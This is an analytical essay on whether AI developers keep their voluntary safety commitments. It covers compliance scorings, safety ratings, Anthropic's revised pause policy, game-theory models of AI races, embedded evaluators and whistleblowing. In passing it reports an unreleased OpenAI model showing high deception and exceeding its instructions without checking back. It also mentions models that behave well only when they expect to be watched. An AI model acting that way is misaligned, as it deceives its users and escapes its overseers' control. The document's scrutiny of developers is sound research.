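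Experiments could provide some of the missing evidence before accidents happen. An outside tester could run the same model repeatedly in a sealed simulation, with one safeguard switched on for half of the runs, and then repeat the trial with other companies' models. If the tester kept the scenarios secret, developers could not train their models for them. Such a trial could confirm or overturn findings like OpenAI's hundredfold result, probably within weeks.

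Even then, researchers would be assuming that whatever prevents small failures also prevents very large ones. That is plausible for an agent that cheats because its training rewarded cheating, but less so for a model that behaves well in minor matters because it expects someone to be watching.

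## Whether developers keep their promises

Nobody outside the AI companies has a full record of what they do, so most research on whether they keep their promises compares those promises with what they publish. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) was the first comprehensive comparison of this kind. It looked for evidence that, by the end of 2024, each company had acted on the eight commitments that companies began making to the White House in July 2023.

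### Scoring the White House commitments

Sixteen companies signed: seven in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. Besides red-teaming, protecting model weights and public reporting, they promised to share information about risks, reward outsiders who report flaws, and mark AI-generated sound and images. They also promised to study AI's risks to society and support work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

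The commitments don't specify what would count as keeping them, so the researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 narrower indicators, each quoted from the text, and gave a company one point or none on each. They used only material the company had published itself. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76% of them. The whole team settled the rest. Vague wording in the commitments caused much of the disagreement.

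One indicator comes from a promise to "empower" trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with harmful uses of a product. A company earned the point only if its documents identified such a team and showed that it had adequate resources, authority to act on risks, or both. Only Google and Inflection earned it, having made trust and safety assessments part of preparing a model for release and authorised their teams to use a full range of tools against malicious users. Anthropic scored zero because, although it describes faster safety work as a company goal, the researchers found nothing about what its trust and safety team was empowered to do.

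The average score was 52%, according to the abstract that Wang and colleagues published. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, and Apple came last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. (The tables in the full paper give 53% overall and 23% for weights. The difference in the weights figure comes from Palantir, a data-analysis company, which has full marks in the tables but is among the eleven zeros in the text.)

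These scores measure disclosure. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything, so a company that scored zero may have acted without saying so. Not disclosing is easiest to excuse on weight security, because describing defences in detail may help a thief. Some signatories also train few models of their own and have little to protect. Wang and colleagues accept both points but observe that at least one company met every weight-security indicator, so the others could probably have disclosed more without endangering their weights.

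The scores can also be too generous. The highest average, 92%, was for marking AI-generated content, partly because companies that make no sound or image models received full marks automatically. Anthropic got four of its 24 points this way, and without those four indicators it would have scored 20 out of 26, or 77%. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. The 52% is therefore the share of promised actions for which companies had published some acceptable evidence, and the share of promises they kept could be higher or lower.

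The scores also do not show what companies would have done without the commitments. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. Membership itself could earn a company two of the 30 points, which explains about 7 percentage points of the gap. Much of the rest may be because the members build leading models and already had staff doing the work the commitments describe.

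### Are cheap and visible promises kept first?

If companies respond mainly to cost and scrutiny, we would expect them to start by keeping the promises that are cheap and easy for outsiders to check. The table sorts some of the indicators by these two criteria. The company counts come from Wang and colleagues, and the costs are rough judgements.

| Promise | Likely safety cost | Can outsiders check it? | Companies with the point, out of 16 |
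| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Report what the model can do | Very low, since it doubles as advertising | Yes | 16 |
| Join a forum on safety standards | Low | Yes | 16 |
| List uses the model is not meant for | Low | Yes | 15 |
| Include AI systems in an existing programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws | Moderate | Yes | 7 |
| Publish safety evaluations | Moderate, and the results may embarrass | Yes | 5 |
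| Share non-public information with government | Moderate | Only that an agreement exists | 2 |
| Red-team for every risk named in the commitments | High | Partly | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | High | Hardly | 1 or 2 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | Low | Yes | 0 |

Most of the table fits the idea, but comparing the top rows with the bottom ones is unfair because a practice that outsiders cannot see will score badly in a study of published evidence, even if every company follows it.

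It is fairer to compare only promises that required companies to publish something. All sixteen companies described what their models could do, but only five published safety evaluations. Secrecy explains little of that gap, since companies had promised to publish both. A more likely explanation is that a list of abilities attracts customers, as Wang and colleagues point out, whereas an evaluation takes specialists' time and may reveal a fault.

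No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI, which should be cheap and visible. The promise is vague, and a company gains little by keeping it. Low cost and visibility are therefore not enough to get companies to keep a promise. It also seems to help if the measure sells the product or protects the company's reputation.

A company can also keep a demanding promise in a way that takes little effort. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, written a year after the first commitments, gives the example of bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who find flaws. Google, Microsoft and Meta all had them, but their programmes excluded jailbreaks and other ways of getting a model to help with misuse. Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who tracks AI companies' safety work, said the commitment was worded so loosely that these programmes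 arguably complied. He thought most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly.

Promises to share information are harder to check. The Frontier Model Forum announced in 2025 that its members had agreed to tell one another about serious vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. In February 2026 it said that they had done so, but it did not say which companies had shared information or what kinds of incident they had reported. The members may well have kept the promise in full, but nobody outside the Forum can verify this.

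### Newer ratings and the Seoul commitments

In the summer of 2026, seven outside experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence gathered up to 3 June, and no company scored higher than a C+.

| Company | Grade | Score, out of a possible 4.3 | Seoul commitments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Signed; safety framework published |
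| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Signed; safety framework published |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Signed; safety framework published |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Signed; safety framework published |
| Z.ai (Zhipu.ai) | D- | 0.88 | Signed; no safety framework published |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | Not signed |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | Signed; safety framework published |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | Not signed |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Signed; no safety framework published |

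The grades measure safety practice in general, so a company can get a failing grade without breaking a promise. DeepSeek, for example, never signed the Seoul commitments. The last column comes closer to measuring compliance, because publishing a framework was the signatories' clearest commitment.

*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025) says that signatories of the Seoul commitments were supposed to publish their safety frameworks before the Paris summit of February 2025. That month The Midas Project (2025), which tracks the commitments, reported that most of the original sixteen signatories, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had fallen short on at least one part. Four more companies later joined. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reported that eight of the twenty, including all three Chinese signatories, had still published no framework. Z.ai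 and Mistral had not published one by June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline.

About 60% of the signatories kept the promise. That is disappointing, because it took little effort, had a deadline, and others could see whether it was kept. However, the twelve that kept it include most of the leading Western developers.

Developers may also publish frameworks before fully implementing them. The Future of Life Institute lists the frameworks of Anthropic and Meta as substantially implemented and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as in progress. The institute based Anthropic's entry on the company's own answer to a survey. It acknowledges that it cannot independently verify what companies say and has to assume that their official reports are true.

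Developers promise so little in some frameworks that keeping those promises would prove little. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing version of every element would reach 54%, so the youth of the AI field does not fully explain the low scores. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, so they could keep their word without taking those steps.

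Wang and colleagues and the institute's panel both rank OpenAI, Anthropic and Google ahead of Meta, though they disagree about which of the three comes first. The ratings also show that independent checking is weak almost everywhere. The panel found that hardly any company gets a truly independent review of its safety evaluations, and seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero for the role of internal audit.

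All three ratings depend mainly on what companies publish, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. A company that writes a lot about safety will tend to do well on all three. The ratings are good evidence about which developers are most open, but much weaker evidence about what those developers do when a promise becomes hard to keep.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI gave some of that evidence on 28 September 2026, when it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. According to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception. The article also reported that the model was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated,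 and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that people had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help.

This is a good example of a developer making a visible sacrifice for safety. OpenAI tested the model, disliked the results and gave up a launch that was only weeks away. If it had treated its tests as a formality, it would have released the model or quietly changed the standard.

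Some circumstances made the decision easier, however. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more models the week before the announcement, so its customers already had something new to use. A model that deceives people and exceeds its instructions is also a poor product. OpenAI's commercial interests therefore partly matched the interests of safety, which would not be true for a model that worked well for customers and was dangerous only in the hands of a terrorist.

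Outsiders also can't tell whether OpenAI was keeping a promise or using its discretion. Jain said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", but outsiders would need to know what the bar was, whether OpenAI had set it before the tests, and how earlier models had scored against it. The public learned of the decision from a Wall Street Journal report, which OpenAI confirmed later that day.

Anthropic offers a second case of restraint. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities and wrote working attacks without human guidance. The institute counts Mythos among the models that companies judged too consequential to release without strong restrictions. Anthropic released a successor, Fable 5, to the public only after adding safeguards.

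Two cases show that leading developers sometimes hold back. People outside the companies can't tell how often, because they have no list of the models that failed a test and were released anyway.

### Late, missing and weakened promises

The record on the other side includes more companies, though the individual failures are mostly less dramatic than a cancelled launch.

Safety testing can be rushed or come too late. In 2024, OpenAI hurried through its internal testing of GPT-4o in one week, according to a Washington Post article cited by Transformer. A whistleblower said staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. Two years later, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". By then, its staff and any system the model could reach had already been exposed to whatever problems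 the testers might find. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside tests related to internal use, so the others may have done the same or worse.

The institute's panel found that none of the nine companies had run human uplift trials on the flagship models it examined. Meta's current framework commits the company to publishing a specification of how its frontier models should behave, but the institute found none for Muse Spark, the Meta model it assessed. Meta may still publish one, so it is too early to say the company has broken its promise.

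The institute's reviewers also concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each diluted or dropped a pledge to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The reviewers described this as moving the goalposts, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

Companies can reasonably argue that revising a safety policy doesn't break a promise, because they always reserved the right to revise it and a policy written in 2023 was bound to contain mistakes. The Seoul commitments allow changes that a company explains. But the companies that signed them also promised to stop if they can't keep risks below the thresholds, with no exception for when rivals are careless. A framework that makes such an exception is hard to reconcile with that promise, unless the company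 also moves its thresholds.

When a developer changes a safety commitment, its explanation matters as much as the change. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that some developers had weakened commitments without a clear justification or a log of what had changed. In those cases, outsiders can't tell whether the developer made the change because it had learned something or because it found the commitment inconvenient.

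The cases suggest that large developers keep most of the promises that are easy to keep and some that are hard, and tend to loosen a hard promise before it forces them to stop. The evidence for this loosening is fairly strong because four companies weakened the same kind of pledge, but their motives are much less certain.

### How breaches come to light

Outsiders have usually learned of safety failures by accident. Hugging Face announced the July intrusion before OpenAI had connected the intrusion with its own test, and the public learned of the employees' earlier warnings from a newspaper. Anthropic and OpenAI have since begun to let outside assessors work inside their companies.

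On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff the kind of access its employees have, the arrangement Amodei has called for. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which described agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

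Such assessors can discover things that people cannot learn from reading company documents. An assessor could compare the date of a safety test with the date staff began using the model, or ask why a team had lowered a threshold. Because METR works inside both companies, it can also compare how the two rivals handle the same problem.

A breach could still stay hidden under these restrictions. An assessor whose agreed scope covers only a model's behaviour may never see how executives decided to release it. A redaction could remove a trade secret or an embarrassing fact, so readers would need to know at least how much was missing and why. A delay of a few weeks may be harmless if the model is already on sale, but a delay that pushes the report past the launch could make its warning useless.

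Assessors also depend on the company for access, and sometimes for money. The Future of Life Institute's panel thought that payments from developers limited the independence of outside testing at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. An assessor may also worry that a company it criticises too sharply won't give it access again. Amodei models the arrangement on bank examiners, who don't have this worry because a bank can't turn them away.

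Employees are the other main source of information, since they see far more than six visitors can and know where to look. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy by June 2026, although Meta and Google DeepMind gave the institute some details of theirs. The policies offer several ways to report a concern, including anonymous ones, but even the best companies scored at or near zero on the standards for investigating a report and for checking that the system works.

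A good policy doesn't guarantee good treatment. The panel found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies. Meta lost the most credit, partly because it enforced an agreement that prevented a former employee from criticising it.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

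The researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's statements about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting sensitive information. Its research would be valuable to a thief or a rival, and even a well-meaning employee can do harm by sharing it carelessly. Safety guidelines also recommend good security, which a company can't maintain without enforcing its rules on sensitive information. But a company can easily stretch a rule against improper disclosure to cover information that is merely embarrassing, and assessors can't do their work if staff are afraid to answer their questions.

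Nobody outside the dispute can say who is right without seeing the investigation's findings and the messages. But even if OpenAI had good grounds in each case, employees who watched three colleagues lose their jobs after a disagreement involving an outside evaluator are likely to be more careful about talking to one. The company could reduce that effect by writing down exactly what staff may tell METR and the other assessors, and by letting the assessors hear from employees without a manager present.

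### Evidence from inside the companies

To settle whether developers keep their promises, someone with verified access would have to compare the promises with test logs, release decisions and security records. More ratings of published documents won't settle it.

A promise must be specific before anyone can check whether a company kept it. "We test our models thoroughly" is too vague, but if a company promises that "we finish these five tests before more than 100 employees use the model," it either did so or didn't. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what evidence would show a company had met them, and suggest a public progress report after six months.

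The assessor, not the company, should then choose which cases to examine. Suppose it picked 60 promised steps at random from the past year and found that staff had completed every one on time. If the company had been skipping one step in twenty, a clean result would occur less than 5% of the time. Twenty clean cases would support a much weaker conclusion, since a company that skipped one step in eight would still pass a 20-case check about 7% of the time.

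The sample should include models the company never released, because the hardest decisions may involve them. It should also include steps the company took before it made any promise. If the company was already running every test it later promised to run, it has kept its word, but the promise has not made anyone safer.

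## Why a developer may skip a costly safety measure

Four companies have loosened their pledges to pause, and outsiders can only guess at their motives. A developer might skip a safety measure because most of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people. It might also fear falling behind a rival that skips the measure, or doubt that the measure works. Each cause needs a different remedy. A convincing trial could persuade a developer that doubts the measure, but one that fears its rivals might accept the result and still skip the measure.

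A developer's behaviour gives some clues about why it skipped a safety measure. If it adopts the measure as soon as its rivals do, it was probably worried about competition. If it adopts the measure after a successful trial, it had doubted that the measure worked. If it would skip a proven measure even with no competitors, it is leaving others to bear the damage. But these causes often mix, and a company has good reason to name the most respectable one.

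### An example with two developers

Suppose two developers each decide whether to follow a guideline that calls for an expensive safety measure. The figures here are illustrative and in billions of dollars a year. If both make the same choice, each has revenue of 10. If only one skips the measure, it releases its product sooner and has revenue of 14, while its rival has 6. The measure costs 2. The chance of a disaster is 1% if neither skips the measure, 3% if one does and 5% if both do. A disaster costs each developer 100, whoever caused it.

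The table gives a developer's expected profit, which is its revenue minus the cost of the measure and the average cost of disasters.

| | Rival follows | Rival skips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer follows | 10 − 2 − 1 = 7 | 6 − 2 − 3 = 1 |
| Developer skips | 14 − 3 = 11 | 10 − 5 = 5 |

Skipping earns the developer 4 more whatever its rival does. If both therefore skip, each earns 5, although each would have earned 7 if both had followed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

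A developer that skips the measure saves its cost of 2 but raises the risk of disaster by two percentage points, which costs the developer 2 on average, so these two effects cancel out. The remaining gain of 4 is revenue taken from the rival. Competition is therefore the only reason to skip the measure in this example, and a developer with no rival would be indifferent.

Other numbers bring out the other causes. Suppose a disaster also costs the rest of society 1,000. When both developers skip, outsiders lose an extra 40 a year on average, but none of that appears in the table. A disaster would have to cost each developer at least 300, three times the assumed figure, before following paid regardless of the rival's choice. (Fines and liability can raise that cost, but only up to what the company is worth.)

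If the developer thinks the measure has only a 50% chance of working, it would be paying 2 to save an expected 1. It would then skip the measure even if it had no competitors.

The earlier example of a race to the top had the opposite result because customers there preferred the developer with the safeguard, while here they prefer the one that ships first. Real markets contain both kinds of customer, and the balance probably differs between safety measures. A bank may pay more for a model that doesn't leak its data, but few customers will wait three months so that a developer can improve its defences against spies.

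### Playing the game more than once

Developers compete again with each new model, so one that skips a safety measure now may see its rival skip it next time. Suppose both follow the guideline until one discovers that the other has skipped the measure, and both skip it from then on. A developer that keeps following the guideline earns 7 in every period, while one that skips earns 11 in the period when it skips and 5 in every later period.

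The better choice depends on *d*, which is how much a developer values the next period relative to the present one. Following the guidelines forever is worth 7/(1 − *d*), and skipping the safety measure is worth 11 + 5*d*/(1 − *d*). Following is at least as good if *d* is two thirds or more.

This assumes that the rival notices a breach straight away. If the rival takes two periods to notice, a developer that skips the measure earns 11 in both periods before cooperation ends. Following the guideline is then worthwhile only if *d*² is at least two thirds, or *d* is about 0.82 or more. A developer with a *d* of 0.75 would follow the guideline if its rival would notice a breach at once, but not if the rival would take two periods.

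An inspector with no power to punish can therefore still change a developer's behaviour, because a rival's response to the inspector's findings serves as the punishment. This partly answers Karpf's objection that evaluators inside companies need serious penalties behind them. But it works only if rivals quickly learn what the inspector found.

A patient company can still have a low *d* if it expects the race to end. Suppose it values next year's profits at 0.9 times today's, but sees a 30% chance that one company will have won by then and the rest will no longer matter. Its *d* is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, just too low for cooperation. So executives who expect AI to reach a decisive level within a few years have less reason to protect their reputation for cooperating, just when a disaster would do the most harm.

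### What the models of AI races add

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a one-time race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team chooses how careful to be. Being careful slows a team down, and only the winner's care affects the chance of disaster. The model uses "enmity" to measure how much a team minds a rival winning safely, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

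If every team knows how capable the others are, the leader's chance of building a safe system equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2, that chance is 20% if the enmity is 1 and 50% if it is 0.4. If the leader were any more careful, the team behind would gain by taking less care and overtaking it. In this model, a race is therefore most dangerous when the teams are close and hostile to each other.

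Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that adding teams can increase the danger and that teams tend to take more risks when they know more about one another's capabilities. In the repeated example, though, information helps because developers learn whether a rival kept its word. An audit of safeguards would mainly provide that kind of information, whereas the comparison of model scores that OpenAI's chief scientist proposed would mainly reveal capabilities. If both analyses are roughly right, developers should be quicker to share audits than scores.

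In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield assumed that developers face a collective-action problem, in which each would gain if all were careful but each is tempted to leave the care to others. They identified five conditions that make cooperation more likely, four of which correspond to the numbers in the table. Companies can raise the reward when both follow (7), cut the gain from skipping alone (11), reduce the loss from following alone (1), or make the outcome worse when both skip (5). For example, if a lone skipper took only 2 from its rival instead of 4, the value of *d* needed for cooperation would fall from two thirds to one half.

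Their fifth condition is trust. A developer with a *d* of 0.75 should follow the guideline in the first period only if it is at least two-thirds confident that its rival will too. Askell and her co-authors therefore recommended correcting false beliefs about how hard rivals are racing, doing joint research, and increasing outside oversight. A developer that wrongly thinks its rival has abandoned safety may cut its own measures, giving the rival a real reason to do the same.

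*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (The Anh Han, Tom Lenaerts and colleagues, 2022) describes a model in which voluntary promises do well. Developers in the model choose between a safe path and a faster one that can lead to a setback, and over time they copy whichever strategy earns more. When the danger is low, society can be better off if developers take the faster path, so punishing everyone who takes it does harm. Han and his colleagues then let developers choose whether to sign an agreement to act safely, with penalties only for those who sign and break it. In a short race, this produced the best result for society at every level of risk studied.

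Supporters of voluntary guidelines can fairly cite that result, but the agreements in the model are binding once signed. The model also assumes that someone detects breaches and imposes the penalty. The White House accord has signatories but lacks the set penalty on which the model's result depends.

Mckay Jensen, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Robert Trager (2023) modelled the effect of subsidising the most careful developer in a race. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, developers divide their spending between safety and performance. Subsidising a developer that was much more concerned about safety than its rivals usually made everyone safer. Subsidising one that was only somewhat more concerned often made things worse, because the harm from a more intense race outweighed the benefit of its extra care. Anthropic's case for staying at the front therefore depends on how much more careful it is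 than its rivals, and being slightly more careful may not be enough.

How well auditors detect unsafe behaviour depends partly on how they are paid. In *Both eyes open* (2024), Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and Han modelled private auditors who check AI companies. If auditors were rewarded only for catching unsafe behaviour, companies adjusted their conduct to the auditors' effort, and auditors no longer had a reason to develop better methods. It worked better to pay auditors routinely and withhold the payment when they missed something they should have found.

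These results all come from assumed payoffs, and nobody has measured the real ones. The models can show which conditions matter, such as a close race or slow detection, but they can't predict how often a particular company will skip a test. To study how a particular company decides, the best available case is a company that has explained its reasoning in public.

### How Anthropic changed its promise to pause

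In early versions of its framework, Anthropic described it as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection. Anthropic would have to pause if the protection wasn't ready.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, point out that that promise always had an exception for rivals. The exception in the 2023 version was narrow. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent.

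The second version, in October 2024, widened the exception. Anthropic could now lower its own safeguards if any other developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. That developer no longer had to be malicious or on the verge of causing a catastrophe. Anthropic promised that if it lowered its safeguards, it would make a serious case to the US government for regulation.

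Anthropic made a smaller change in May 2025, the month it first switched on its stronger safeguards. It removed sophisticated insiders from the list of people its security had to stop. Anthropic explained that few employees could steal a model, and that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people getting past a model's filters. The reasoning is plausible, but a company that narrows a standard just before having to meet it looks as though it changed the standard in order to pass.

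In Version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026, Anthropic separated what it would do regardless of other companies from what it thought the whole industry should do, and moved the most demanding protections to the second list. It gave a collective-action problem as the reason. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

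In the example's terms, Anthropic expected to get the 1 that goes to a developer that follows alone. It also argued that following alone could be bad for the world, whereas the table shows only that it is bad for the developer. The earlier comparison of a careful developer with a careless one showed that whether the world is worse off depends on how much the careful one improves its rivals by staying in the race.

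Besides competition, Anthropic cited its ambiguous test results, a political climate that had turned against regulation, and later protections that one company might be unable to achieve alone. Doubts about measurement and feasibility therefore contributed, and an agreement among rivals would not have removed them.

Anthropic has revised the policy four more times, and on 2 December it still listed version 3.4, from July 2026, as current. An April revision clarified that the company may pause in situations the policy doesn't cover.

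### Three commitments that depend on rivals

Anthropic replaced its general promise to pause with three commitments that apply only under particular competitive conditions. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or dramatically accelerate AI progress.

If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it promises to delay development and release until it has a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

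Anthropic promises that if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can contain the risk, it will match or exceed their overall protection and again delay if necessary. This matters because a developer in the example would still gain 4 by skipping when it knows its rival is following, and Anthropic has promised to forgo that gain.

The remaining commitment is broader but weaker. If a competitor adopts a significantly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a "significant effort" to match it, but does not promise a delay.

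None of these commitments requires Anthropic to pause when it is level with its rivals and at least one of them is careless. That is close to the situation Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found most dangerous, and to the one Anthropic expects. In that situation, the policy lets the company decide whether to pause. But if Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by pointing to the risks other developers already create, it must explain how it compares with them, and both its board and the trust that oversees the company must approve the report.

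The definition of "highly capable" determines when the two commitments to delay take effect. Anthropic says the definition has proved difficult to make precise. In July it specified that a model would not count as causing a dramatic acceleration if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. This is a defensible reading of "acceleration", but it means AI could be doing a very large share of the research before either commitment applied.

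A developer may also skip a measure because it is waiting for others to go first. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strong protections and keep the option of lowering them, but now it starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if others do. If two developers both say "I will if you will", both can wait indefinitely and end up with 5 each. Anthropic has promised to keep its existing safeguards whatever its rivals do, so this problem arises only for the more expensive ones it may need later.

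### The charge of broken trust

Critics complain that Anthropic let people believe it was bound to pause. Williams and Freund report that many people read the promise that way, even though a footnote contained an exception, and that Anthropic did not correct them. Some critics add that people relied on the promise when deciding where to work or which policies to support. They argue that a company has not made a commitment if it can delete a condition whenever the condition becomes inconvenient.

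Anthropic replies that it always intended the policy to change as it learned, and that it would rather admit what it cannot do alone than keep a promise it expects to break. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, accepted that the biggest change was moving away from an implied promise to pause. The company also argues that the old policy discouraged it from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger enormous costs. The new policy requires regular reports on overall risk, including risk from some models used only inside the company.

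Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but became more positive. They value the new reports and public safety goals, and they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They still worry that if Anthropic admits to unacceptable risk in a report, it will attract much less attention than a pause would have, and that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the added openness. They also suggest commitments that Anthropic could have made alone without giving up much, such as a minimum number of safety staff.

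The reply addresses the charge of dishonesty about the future better than the charge about the past. Announcing a change is more honest than quietly ignoring a rule, but it doesn't help people who had already relied on the rule. A company that has rewritten one central promise should also expect rivals to trust its next one less, which makes cooperation harder in the repeated game. If a developer needs to be two-thirds confident that its rival will follow, and is only 60% confident, it will skip the measure.

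Nine months later, Anthropic did delay the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). It also adopted an experimental 14-day wait before using a frontier-advancing model in research on more capable successors. No specific incident had prompted the delay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The company had raised $81 billion in its stock market debut less than two weeks before the announcement.

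This is evidence against the example's simplest prediction, that a developer never takes a costly measure alone. Amodei said that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so if Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay used up about half of it. OpenAI had paused some of its training in September, which may have reduced how much ground Anthropic lost by delaying.

Outsiders can't yet tell how much Anthropic sacrificed in its announced pause. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asked whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and would use its computers for later stages of training. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. A third thought Amodei would not throw away trust for a minor gain unless superintelligence were only months away. This follows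 the logic of a repeated game, in which concern for future trust restrains a developer less near the end of a race.

### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind refer to rivals

Other developers' policies have similar exceptions. The table compares the second and third versions of Anthropic's policy with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025.

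| Policy | Condition | What the company may do or must do | Limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent protection | May lower its own protection | Must press the US government for regulation |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Anthropic has a clear lead, or all relevant rivals can contain the risk | Must delay if its own protection is inadequate | Only for "highly capable" models |
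| OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI rigorously confirms that a rival has a system with High or Critical capability and lacks comparable safeguards | May lower the safeguards it requires for that danger | Must judge that overall risk will not meaningfully rise, announce the change and stay more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar measures | May decline to adopt some measures itself | None in the clause |

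Under its rule, OpenAI needs good evidence about its rivals before it can relax its safeguards. Anthropic has to tighten its safeguards only if it has good evidence about its rivals. Companies usually know little about one another's safeguards, and when the evidence is poor, OpenAI must keep the stronger safeguards, but Anthropic can decide for itself whether to tighten its own.

OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the rival sets a low standard if the rival has almost no safeguards. The requirement that the change not meaningfully increase the overall risk is a more useful limit, but OpenAI would judge this itself. If five developers each added a tenth to the existing risk and each called its own share negligible, together they would raise the risk by half.

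Google DeepMind's clause is the loosest. Its rationale is that some protections benefit society much less if only one company adopts them. This is true of measures against theft, since a thief who can't steal one company's model may steal another's. It is less true of monitoring a company's own agents, which prevents accidents regardless of what other companies do. A better clause would name the measures whose benefit depends on rivals adopting them too, and commit the company to the rest unconditionally.

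### Customers, reputation, staff and insurers

Amodei argues that the market also pushes developers towards safety, mainly through recruits who tell rivals why they chose Anthropic, and sometimes through customers and the media. He considers these pressures "very strong" and thinks people underestimate them because they work without anyone organising them. He says Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or much of its commercial lead to do what it thought right.

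Mowshowitz likes the recruiting effect but worries that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise a practice they don't much care about, leading other companies to overestimate how much it matters to recruits. He also thinks Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes does not.

Pressure from staff is probably the strongest of these, because staff can see skipped tests that customers never hear about, and leading researchers are hard to replace. In the example, a developer would no longer gain from skipping a measure if it expected resignations to cost it 4 a year. But employees at a company about to list its shares may have a lot of money at stake in its success. Those who care most about safety may also leave early, leaving the company without the people most likely to object next time.

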